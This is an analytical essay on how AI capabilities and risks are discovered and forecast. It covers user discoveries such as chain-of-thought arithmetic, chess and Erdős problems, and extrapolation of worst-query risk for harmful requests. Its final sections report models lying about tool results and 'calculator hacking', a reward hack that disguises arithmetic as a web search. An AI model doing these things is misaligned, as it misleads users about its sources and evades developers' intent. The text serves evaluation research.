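A fuzzer labels each program path automatically, so two software testers who run the same inputs get the same f1, the number of paths seen exactly once. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed way to count capabilities. Suppose one evaluator sorts 10,000 replies into 40 broad types, such as "translation" and "coding", and every type turns up many times. Then f1 is zero, and so is the estimated discovery probability. Another evaluator sorts the same replies by language, subject and technique, and finds 3,000 types that appear once, which makes the estimate 30%. Both have applied the formula correctly, and nothing in the replies shows whose categories are right.

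Tasks also combine. A modest list of 100 subjects, 50 languages, 20 formats and 30 operations (summarise, correct, translate and so on) gives 3 million combinations. If ten tools can each be on or off, the total passes 3 billion. Many of these are predictable, since a model that can summarise contracts in English and recipes in Polish can probably summarise contracts in Polish. But there is no general rule for predicting which combinations will work, even when each part works separately, and longer tasks can combine more parts than any list could include.

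The statistics also require hit rates to stay fairly stable during the search. Tools can change those rates because they change what a model can do. When the GPT-4 red teamer connected the model to chemistry software, tasks that had been out of reach became possible, much as a fuzzer reaches new code once it gets the opening bytes of a file right. A new prompting technique can have the same effect without any change to the model. An estimate made before the new tool or technique applies only to the earlier setup.

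A model may answer the same question differently each time, but testers can handle this by treating the random element as part of the input. Conversations are harder to handle because each reply depends on what came before. Böhme suggests restoring exactly the same state before every test of software whose behaviour depends on its past. Evaluators can do that in a laboratory, but users' chats start from many different states.

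Tests can also produce a new kind of behaviour without anyone recognising it. In Böhme's example, a fuzzer generates an input that lets an attacker gain extra privileges on a computer, then moves on because no software was checking for that. A new chatbot capability is just as easy to miss, because it may look like an ordinary good answer.

Evaluators can't say what percentage of a model's capabilities a test suite covers, because the total has no agreed unit and changes with the tools. Good–Turing can still help with narrower questions. If evaluators fix the categories, the model version, the tools and the way they draw prompts, they can compare groups of testers or check whether a week of open-ended probing is still finding new things. A high estimated chance of finding something new is a good reason to continue, but a low one may only mean that these testers, using these categories, are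 unlikely to find much more.

### What the argument against a complete suite proves

No finite test suite is complete. For any suite and any model, another model could give the same replies on every test but behave differently on an input outside the suite. Evaluators could not tell the two models apart from the test results. To conclude anything about untested inputs, they must assume something about how behaviour on those inputs relates to behaviour on the tested ones.

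A complete, finite test suite does exist in principle for a chatbot that accepts text up to a fixed length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 pieces each, and no one could test more than a vanishing fraction of them. Repeated sampling and access to live websites make the task even larger. No feasible suite can therefore prove, from its results alone, that a capability is absent.

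The argument gives no reason to favour users, since their tries are also finite, and it doesn't prove that the suite missed anything. Perhaps no training method would ever produce the imagined model.

Much therefore depends on how reasonable the added assumption is. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme recalls John Rushby's 1992 comparison of software with bridges. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and infer that the rest is safe, because a physical structure behaves continuously. Software can behave quite differently after a tiny change in its input, so Rushby saw little reason to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that methods such as Good–Turing do not require continuity, because they estimate how often something new will happen without predicting what it will be. That answers Rushby's objection for rates, but evaluators often want to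 know whether a model has one particular dangerous ability, which a rate doesn't show.

### If a few general factors explain most scores

A defender of test suites can answer that real AI models are much more regular than the imagined one. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and legal questions too. If one or two underlying factors account for most of the differences in benchmark scores, a moderate number of tests may be enough to measure those factors. Evaluators could then predict how a model would do on tasks they never tried, and few unlisted capabilities would surprise them.

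The objection is strong for typical performance. Suppose that a single general factor explains 80% of the variation between models on every task, an assumption that is generous to the objection. The rest of the variation is specific to each task and has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, measured in standard deviations of the scores. If these task-specific parts are independent, their average over 50 tasks has a standard deviation of only 0.45/√50, or about 0.06, so someone who knows the general factor can predict the 50-task average almost perfectly.

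The same model can still do much better than predicted on some tasks. Suppose there are 10,000 untested tasks, and the specific parts of the model's scores on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation 0.45 times that of the scores. The largest of 10,000 such values lies, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The model would therefore beat its prediction by about 3.85 × 0.45, or 1.7 standard deviations of the scores, on the task where it beats it most. A model that is average overall would do better on that task than about 96% of models, but evaluators couldn't use the general factor to identify the task.

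If the general factor explained 95% of the variation, the largest surprise would shrink to about 0.9 standard deviations. Related tasks would also share some of their specific parts, leaving fewer separate chances for a peak. General factors therefore limit the likely height of peaks, and a model that is weak everywhere else is unlikely to be an expert at breaking into networks. But a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs to know the height of that peak, for which even an accurate average is a poor substitute. Ganguli and colleagues described a similar case, an abrupt jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

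Researchers also calculate the factors only from differences between models on existing tests. If every model scores zero on a task, that task contributes nothing to the factors until one succeeds. A capability that appears only with a new tool or a better prompt is missing for the same reason. Some of what users find is not a matter of ability, so a score for general ability would not have helped predict, for example, that Bing's chatbot would declare its love for a journalist.

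## What users found first, and what evaluators found first

Nobody knows the hit rates for most capabilities, so we can't calculate whether users find the important ones before evaluators do. Past cases provide some evidence, but many well-known stories about user discoveries are weaker than they first appear.

### A rule for counting cases

A capability counts as found by users if the released model already had it, the release documents did not report it, and someone outside the company demonstrated it first.

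A case can look like a user discovery when it isn't. The developer may have updated the model since release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so users may be seeing something that wasn't there earlier. Or an outsider may have built a new scaffold, which would show that the model can do more with better tools, but the evaluators may not have had those tools.

When a user seems to have found a capability first, the hardest possibility to rule out is that the developer already knew about it and did not publish. In *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, Andrew Mayne describes how he and his colleagues at OpenAI explored models in the company's Slack chat and at hackathons, where they sometimes discovered capabilities they hadn't known about. He thinks he was the first to discover that a GPT-3 model could write Mermaid, a notation for flowcharts. He also got a GPT-3 model to write a 3D printer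 file that printed as a plain block. A user who later made a flowchart with GPT-3 could easily have believed she was the first.

### Arithmetic in a text game, 2020

GPT-3 provides one of the clearest examples of users discovering a capability. When OpenAI introduced the model in May 2020, it reported that GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic such as multiplication. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, a way round this was found that July by early users of OpenAI's programming interface and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. When they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through a problem one step at a time, the model could solve problems that it got wrong when asked for the answer directly.

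Gwern explains the effect with a simple calculation. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets them all right with probability P^n. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and even a modest increase in P can make a correct answer much more likely. For a five-step problem, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

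*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post by an early AI Dungeon user, describes how the user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the task into two parts and prompting it again when it explained a part badly. The user called the idea unoriginal and estimated that any patient person could reproduce the results in an hour. One reader pasted in the opening question, got a much worse answer, and asked whether there was a tutorial.

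The delay between release and discovery depends on whose discovery counts. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, dates the discovery to the academic paper that named chain-of-thought prompting, published 19 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. According to Gwern, the players found the technique in about two months, and academic groups rediscovered it later.

The case meets the rule, at least on the public record. The players only had to change their wording and needed no update or new software. OpenAI's staff may have privately tried asking the model to show its working, since the idea is not unusual, but OpenAI had published only the failure. Arithmetic was a listed capability, but the tests asked for the answer straight away. Gwern notes that by 2023 developers routinely trained models on worked-out reasoning, so this particular gap has closed.

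### Chess, 2023

Chess is another case, and users discovered this ability much faster. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on a Monday in September 2023. That week, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote that people online had quickly discovered that the model, designed just to write English text, could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human. The programmer Grant Slatton (2023) posted his results late on Monday 18 September, apparently the day of release. He rated the model at about 1800 Elo, the strength of a good club player. It beat level 4 of the chess program Stockfish, which he rated at 1700, lost respectably to level 5, which he rated at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

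This was one person's informal estimate, but others reached a similar figure. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an earlier post by another outsider, had put ChatGPT at around 1000 with the right prompt. A later correction to the post put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000.

Slatton had tested GPT-4 earlier and reported that it could not play chess. He had hoped for a rating of about 1000, but the model lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, even when he described the board and asked it to reason in writing. After testing the new model, he concluded that only models trained for chat had this problem. An evaluation team with the same GPT-4 results might reasonably have dropped chess from its tests, and would then have missed the ability in the next model.

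OpenAI may not have been surprised, though. GPT-4's training data included chess games, limited to players rated 1800 or higher, according to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models. The paper does not establish what went into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but somebody at OpenAI had selected chess games by the strength of the players, and a company that does this may well check whether its models can play. Slatton and others have a good claim to the first public demonstration, but it is doubtful that they told OpenAI anything new.

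### Photographs, 2025

One of the most popular stories of a user discovery does not meet the rule. OpenAI released o3, a model that can reason about images and search the web, on 16 April 2025. The next day, *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) reported that users had quickly discovered that o3 was good at working out where a photo was taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) also credited users with the discovery.

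But according to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, the craze seems to have begun with an example in OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI probably showed the ability first. *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) adds that the ability had "been around for a while" before o3.

Users did help measure how well o3 could locate photos. Willison (2025) describes a five-round contest in which Sam Patterson, a master-level player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, guessed closer in three rounds but narrowly lost on points because o3 was so accurate in the other two. Five rounds are too few to show which is better. A user's chat history can also skew a casual test. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, reports that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory because the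 model was using his earlier conversations as clues.

### Amateurs and open problems, 2025–2026

The best recent candidates come from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom has collected many of them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of them to OpenAI's models in December 2025. Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had studied some mathematics at college before dropping out.

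They announced their first success, problem 333, on Christmas morning. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, they had used the Pro version to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof this time, and Barreto used a separate AI tool, Aristotle, to check the logic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives the same date for the first autonomous solution to an Erdős problem confirmed by Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.

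GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so Barreto and Price learned to make a problem sound easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable.

In April 2026 Price obtained a more important result with a single prompt to a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and specialists had tried and failed to solve it. The model took about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. It used a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the raw proof was quite poor and that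 experts had to work out what it meant. Price, who had not known the problem's history, sent the answer to Barreto. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted the experts, without whom the proof might have gone unnoticed.

A test suite could easily have missed this ability. Evaluators certainly tested mathematics, but most tests use problems with known answers so that evaluators can mark them, and an open problem has no known answer. A neutral statement that a problem was unsolved might also have made the model less likely to attempt it, as it did for Barreto and Price.

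It is less clear how surprising the results were. In October 2025 OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). An original proof goes further than a literature search, but Barreto, one of the paper's authors, stresses that GPT-5.2 Pro's arguments for problem 728 and three others closely follow earlier human work. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, likewise describes AI systems as still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. The amateurs' claim to have found something first is therefore stronger for the particular proofs than for a general ability to do research mathematics, which OpenAI was already promoting.

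Feng and colleagues also describe a clear case of a company knowing first. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model on all 700 problems then marked as open. The agent addressed 13 of them, either with an original argument or by finding an old solution. Before the team published at the end of January, other people had independently reached five of the 13 results. A reader following the news in mid-January would have credited outsiders with all five. Problem 728 was not among the 13, so it remains the amateurs' find. DeepMind's results also don't show what OpenAI knew about its own model.

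### Where evaluators were first

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model could complete the attack under those conditions, but ten attempts leave its success rate very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. A real network with people defending it may be harder to attack.

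Long tasks like this favour evaluators. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, completing the whole attack 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% on each step. At 90% per step, the attack would succeed 3.4% of the time, and at 80%, less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary users who weren't testing for the capability would be unlikely to come across it. The institute had listed it and built a test for it, much as a red teamer had looked for chemistry risks in GPT-4.

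Evaluators and developers have also taken the lead on harder mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that until May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results on Erdős problems, which surprised Bloom because the companies were giving the problems so much attention. Then on 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 question about points in a plane. On 1 August it announced ten more mathematical results from Astra, another model it had not yet released.

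In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave models a fairer test on open problems. Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and each model had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check, so the test needed no answer key. With one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

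In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. It resolved one in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of resolving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Adamczewski and Bloom ran two to five completed attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, all unsuccessful, so Astra may be able to resolve some of those too. The five successes cost more than $220,000 in computing across all attempts, which few hobbyists could afford.

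Evaluators usually get a model before the public does, so when they find a capability first, that doesn't show that users would have missed it. Users might have found it a week later. It is more informative when users find a capability first after release, because this shows that evaluators missed it despite their head start, or at least did not report it.

### Listed capabilities, asked for in new ways

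The cases fit the idea that evaluators do well on listed capabilities when they work hard to elicit them, and the network attack is the clearest example. Most of the capabilities that users found first were also listed. Arithmetic was a standard test for GPT-3, and mathematics was an obvious thing to test in GPT-5.2. Even chess was something an outsider had already tried with GPT-4. In each case outsiders succeeded with a different prompt, a different version of the model or a question that a normal test suite could not grade. The clearest unlisted capability that users found is GPT-3's ability to write websites in JavaScript, though that account relies on Amodei's recollection.

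The people who made these discoveries were also atypical users. Slatton was deliberately testing whether a model could play chess, and Barreto and Price were working through a list of unsolved problems. The AI Dungeon players come closest to accidental discovery, but even they had to coax the model. These discoveries required a few people with an unusual interest and a lot of patience, not a million people. A company may struggle to identify such people before release, and a large release is a crude way to include them.

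The amateurs also benefited from working on obscure problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their system resolved had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao similarly says that automated methods are well suited to working through large numbers of neglected problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. This supports the argument based on the variety of users.

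Users found no dangerous capabilities in the cases here. That might be because evaluators catch them first, because ordinary use rarely elicits them, or because people who find them keep quiet.

### Successes get reported and failures do not

These cases are weak evidence because people hear about a discovery only if somebody publicises it. Tao (2026) points out that individuals and AI companies have little incentive to report that a model made no progress on a problem, and that such reports rarely spread. He puts the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems at only about one or two percent. With more than 600 problems still open, that would mean perhaps 6 to 12 successes, each of which can make the news.

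DeepMind's December search is unusual because Feng and colleagues published the failures as well.

| Stage of DeepMind's search | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the system's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
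| Apparently new solutions, including partial ones | 5 |

A company could truthfully have announced that its AI had made original progress on five open problems, even though the success rate was 0.7% and 137 of the 200 answers were fundamentally wrong. The team had counted nine apparently new solutions before it searched the literature more thoroughly. Its experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

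Counts of successes can also combine different kinds of achievement. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025. The tools mostly helped by finding existing solutions, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input.

Publicity can distort the comparison between users and evaluators even if every report is true. Suppose evaluators find 900 capabilities in a year and users find 100. If 2% of the evaluators' finds and 40% of the users' finds attract attention, the public hears of 18 from evaluators and 40 from users. These numbers are invented, but users' finds plausibly do attract attention more often. An amateur who beats the experts makes a good story, while an evaluator's find may appear only as a line in a long technical document. The AI Dungeon players were still attracting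 attention six years later, in the 2026 article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, which Gwern lists in *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*.

Secrecy may have the opposite effect. Developers have reasons to withhold details of dangerous capabilities, and may train a model to refuse certain requests before release, so the public never learns what the evaluators saw. Some users also have reasons to keep their discoveries private. The cases above exclude both groups' unpublished discoveries, and we can't tell from published reports which group has more of them.

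A proper comparison would need a record of everything each side tried, including the failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have started such a record for language models and open mathematical problems, which Tao commends. According to *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" there means only that a model claimed to have a solution, so mathematicians still have to check each one. Erdős problems are also unusually easy to count because they are numbered, whereas a chatbot's capabilities have no agreed unit.

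## Forecasting from test samples and replayed conversations

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait to see what users discover, so it has to forecast what they will encounter from what it can observe beforehand. Researchers have tried extrapolating from small sets of test queries, measuring the probability of rare replies directly, and giving a new model the conversations that people had with an older one.

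### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Most tests record only whether a query produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single reply will almost certainly be a refusal, but the elicitation probability is still 0.001. Two queries that both look safe after one try can have elicitation probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

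The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. It shows how well the most effective of those queries would work. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Here p_1 to p_n are the elicitation probabilities. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A model can therefore be likely to misbehave for somebody even if no single query reliably makes it misbehave.

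Evaluators might want the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries when they have only 900. A larger sample will usually contain a larger maximum, and Jones and colleagues found that the maximum tends to grow in a regular way. To use this, they first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Higher probabilities have higher scores. A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93, and 1 in 2 has 0.37.

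They then take the ten highest scores in the test set. In a set of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about 10 in 1,000 reach the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions:

ln(fraction of queries that reach score Q) = aQ + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast for a larger number of queries, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n reaches. The fraction is then 1/n, so

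ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since ln(1/n) is the same as −ln n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The printed paper has ln n − b in this last formula, which does not follow from the line before it.) Evaluators can turn the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. If the forecast worst-query risk is 10^−x, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies x by three quarters.

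| Queries | x | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

In the test, the best query worked only once in 1,000 tries. Among a billion queries, evaluators should expect the best one to work about three times in ten.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a score x is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. For high scores ε is small, so this chance is close to ε, whose logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation probabilities follow this pattern rather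 than the other two. Jones and colleagues expect it by analogy with the smooth fall in a model's loss as developers add computing power, so the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

Assuming a shape for the tail also makes such long forecasts possible. The methods from ecology do not assume one, so they cannot forecast nearly as far beyond the sample.

### How far off the extrapolations were

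Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation and no sampling. They then compared forecasts made from small subsets of the queries with the results for the rest.

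Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. Each set of 100,000 queries allows only one such split, so with four models and 19 substances, that percentage is probably based on at most 76 forecasts. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, and 34% were underestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, underestimated more than twice as often.

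A factor of ten is a generous margin, but the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by no more than one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. These errors were small in absolute terms, since the chance of one exact sentence is usually tiny.

That exact sentence is also a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. The typical forecast of worst-query risk was off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

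The method also worked for behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasts to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, and trains the agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

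Jones and colleagues' experiments forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They think the trend would hold that far. However, when they used forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, and fitting a line to earlier queries doesn't capture that change.

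### Measuring rare replies with fewer samples

An extrapolation is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities it uses, and measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million replies from each model to find harmful replies that sampling once per request had missed. Repeated sampling also revealed differences between models that had looked alike. With one reply per request, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests. With repeated sampling, the share rose to 63.9% for Qwen and 74.0% for Llama.

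Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from an altered model and reweighting them. For a given query, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and A(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The original model's chance of a harmful reply is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing by A(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

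sum of P(x) h(x) = sum of A(x) × [P(x)/A(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's replies, where each harmful reply has weight P(x)/A(x) and each harmless one has weight zero. Evaluators can therefore estimate it by sampling replies from the altered model and averaging their weights. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the altered model has some chance of producing every harmful reply the original could.

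Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in five. If all harmful replies have the same weight, that weight is (1/10,000) ÷ (1/5), or 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies to be as precise.

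The actual saving was much smaller, a factor of 10 to 20, partly because the weights vary. If the original model occasionally writes a harmful reply that the altered model almost never writes, that reply has a very large weight, and the estimate depends on whether it appears in the sample.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against plain counts from 10,000 replies. They left out requests with a count of zero, which excluded about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the rarest replies, for which the method would save the most sampling. Even a count of ten in 10,000 is a rough benchmark, since it is consistent with any rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

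Evaluators can also use these estimates to forecast results for new queries. If F is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. If 1% of test queries exceed it, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues made 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests and used 30% of the rewordings to predict results for the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the study tested forecasts only for new wordings of requests already sampled.

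The formula also fails when no test query exceeds the threshold, because F is then 1 and the forecast risk is zero. Jones and colleagues' line can extend past the highest value in the sample, so the two methods complement each other well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests combining its own sampling method with the line, which would make the forecast from direct estimates of elicitation probabilities.

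Angell and colleagues' version requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside evaluators will often be unable to use it. It has also been tested on small models that answer without lengthy reasoning. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of sampling to find rare replies, but Angell and colleagues describe its experiments as mainly about how readable a model's short stories are.

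### Replaying real conversations

Both approaches leave open where the queries should come from. A developer with an earlier model on the market has an obvious source, which is what people said to that model. In 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI uses such conversations. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
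2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, the researchers fix a grader, a language model with instructions for recognising it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

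The study used about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, encouraging emotional dependence, inventing facts and lying about the results of tools.

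For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Three releases gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the usual tests 7. Across all 27, the simulation was right about 20 and the usual tests about 16.

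The usual tests got the direction of six large changes wrong or could not predict it, and three of those changes involved extremist content. The tests had recorded no failures of this kind by any of the models, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the usual tests in 7. Being unable to detect a change is still a weakness, and extremist content became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though it remained below 5 in 100,000 replies.

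Forecasting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts in occurrences per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
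| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. It did so for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the prediction (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test for improvement). A forecast scores worse the less probable it made the actual outcome, so large errors on common behaviours count heavily. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools, its biggest success.

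The simulation did beat the simple forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. The researchers reasonably argue that such changes matter most, but they could identify those 11 behaviours only after release. The simple forecast, which assumes no change, is also bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed. Before release, a developer sees only the forecasts, and for GPT-5.4 these gave little warning. Five of the 20 behaviours more than doubled in frequency from GPT-5.2. Compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates, the forecasts showed a doubling for only one of those five, lying about tools.

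OpenAI published an earlier set of forecasts when it released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents them as a further sign that very significant increases were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. The forecasts in the table are newer and come from an improved simulation. The researchers froze them on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

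### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search, so a user could think the answer came from something it had looked up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The system card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

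The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by more than 80% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, when in fact it tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfectly realistic simulation should have reproduced the actual rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without that mismatch, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, the errors came more from this version of the simulation than from changes in what users ask. But a developer cannot run this check before release, because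 it requires the new model's own conversations with users.

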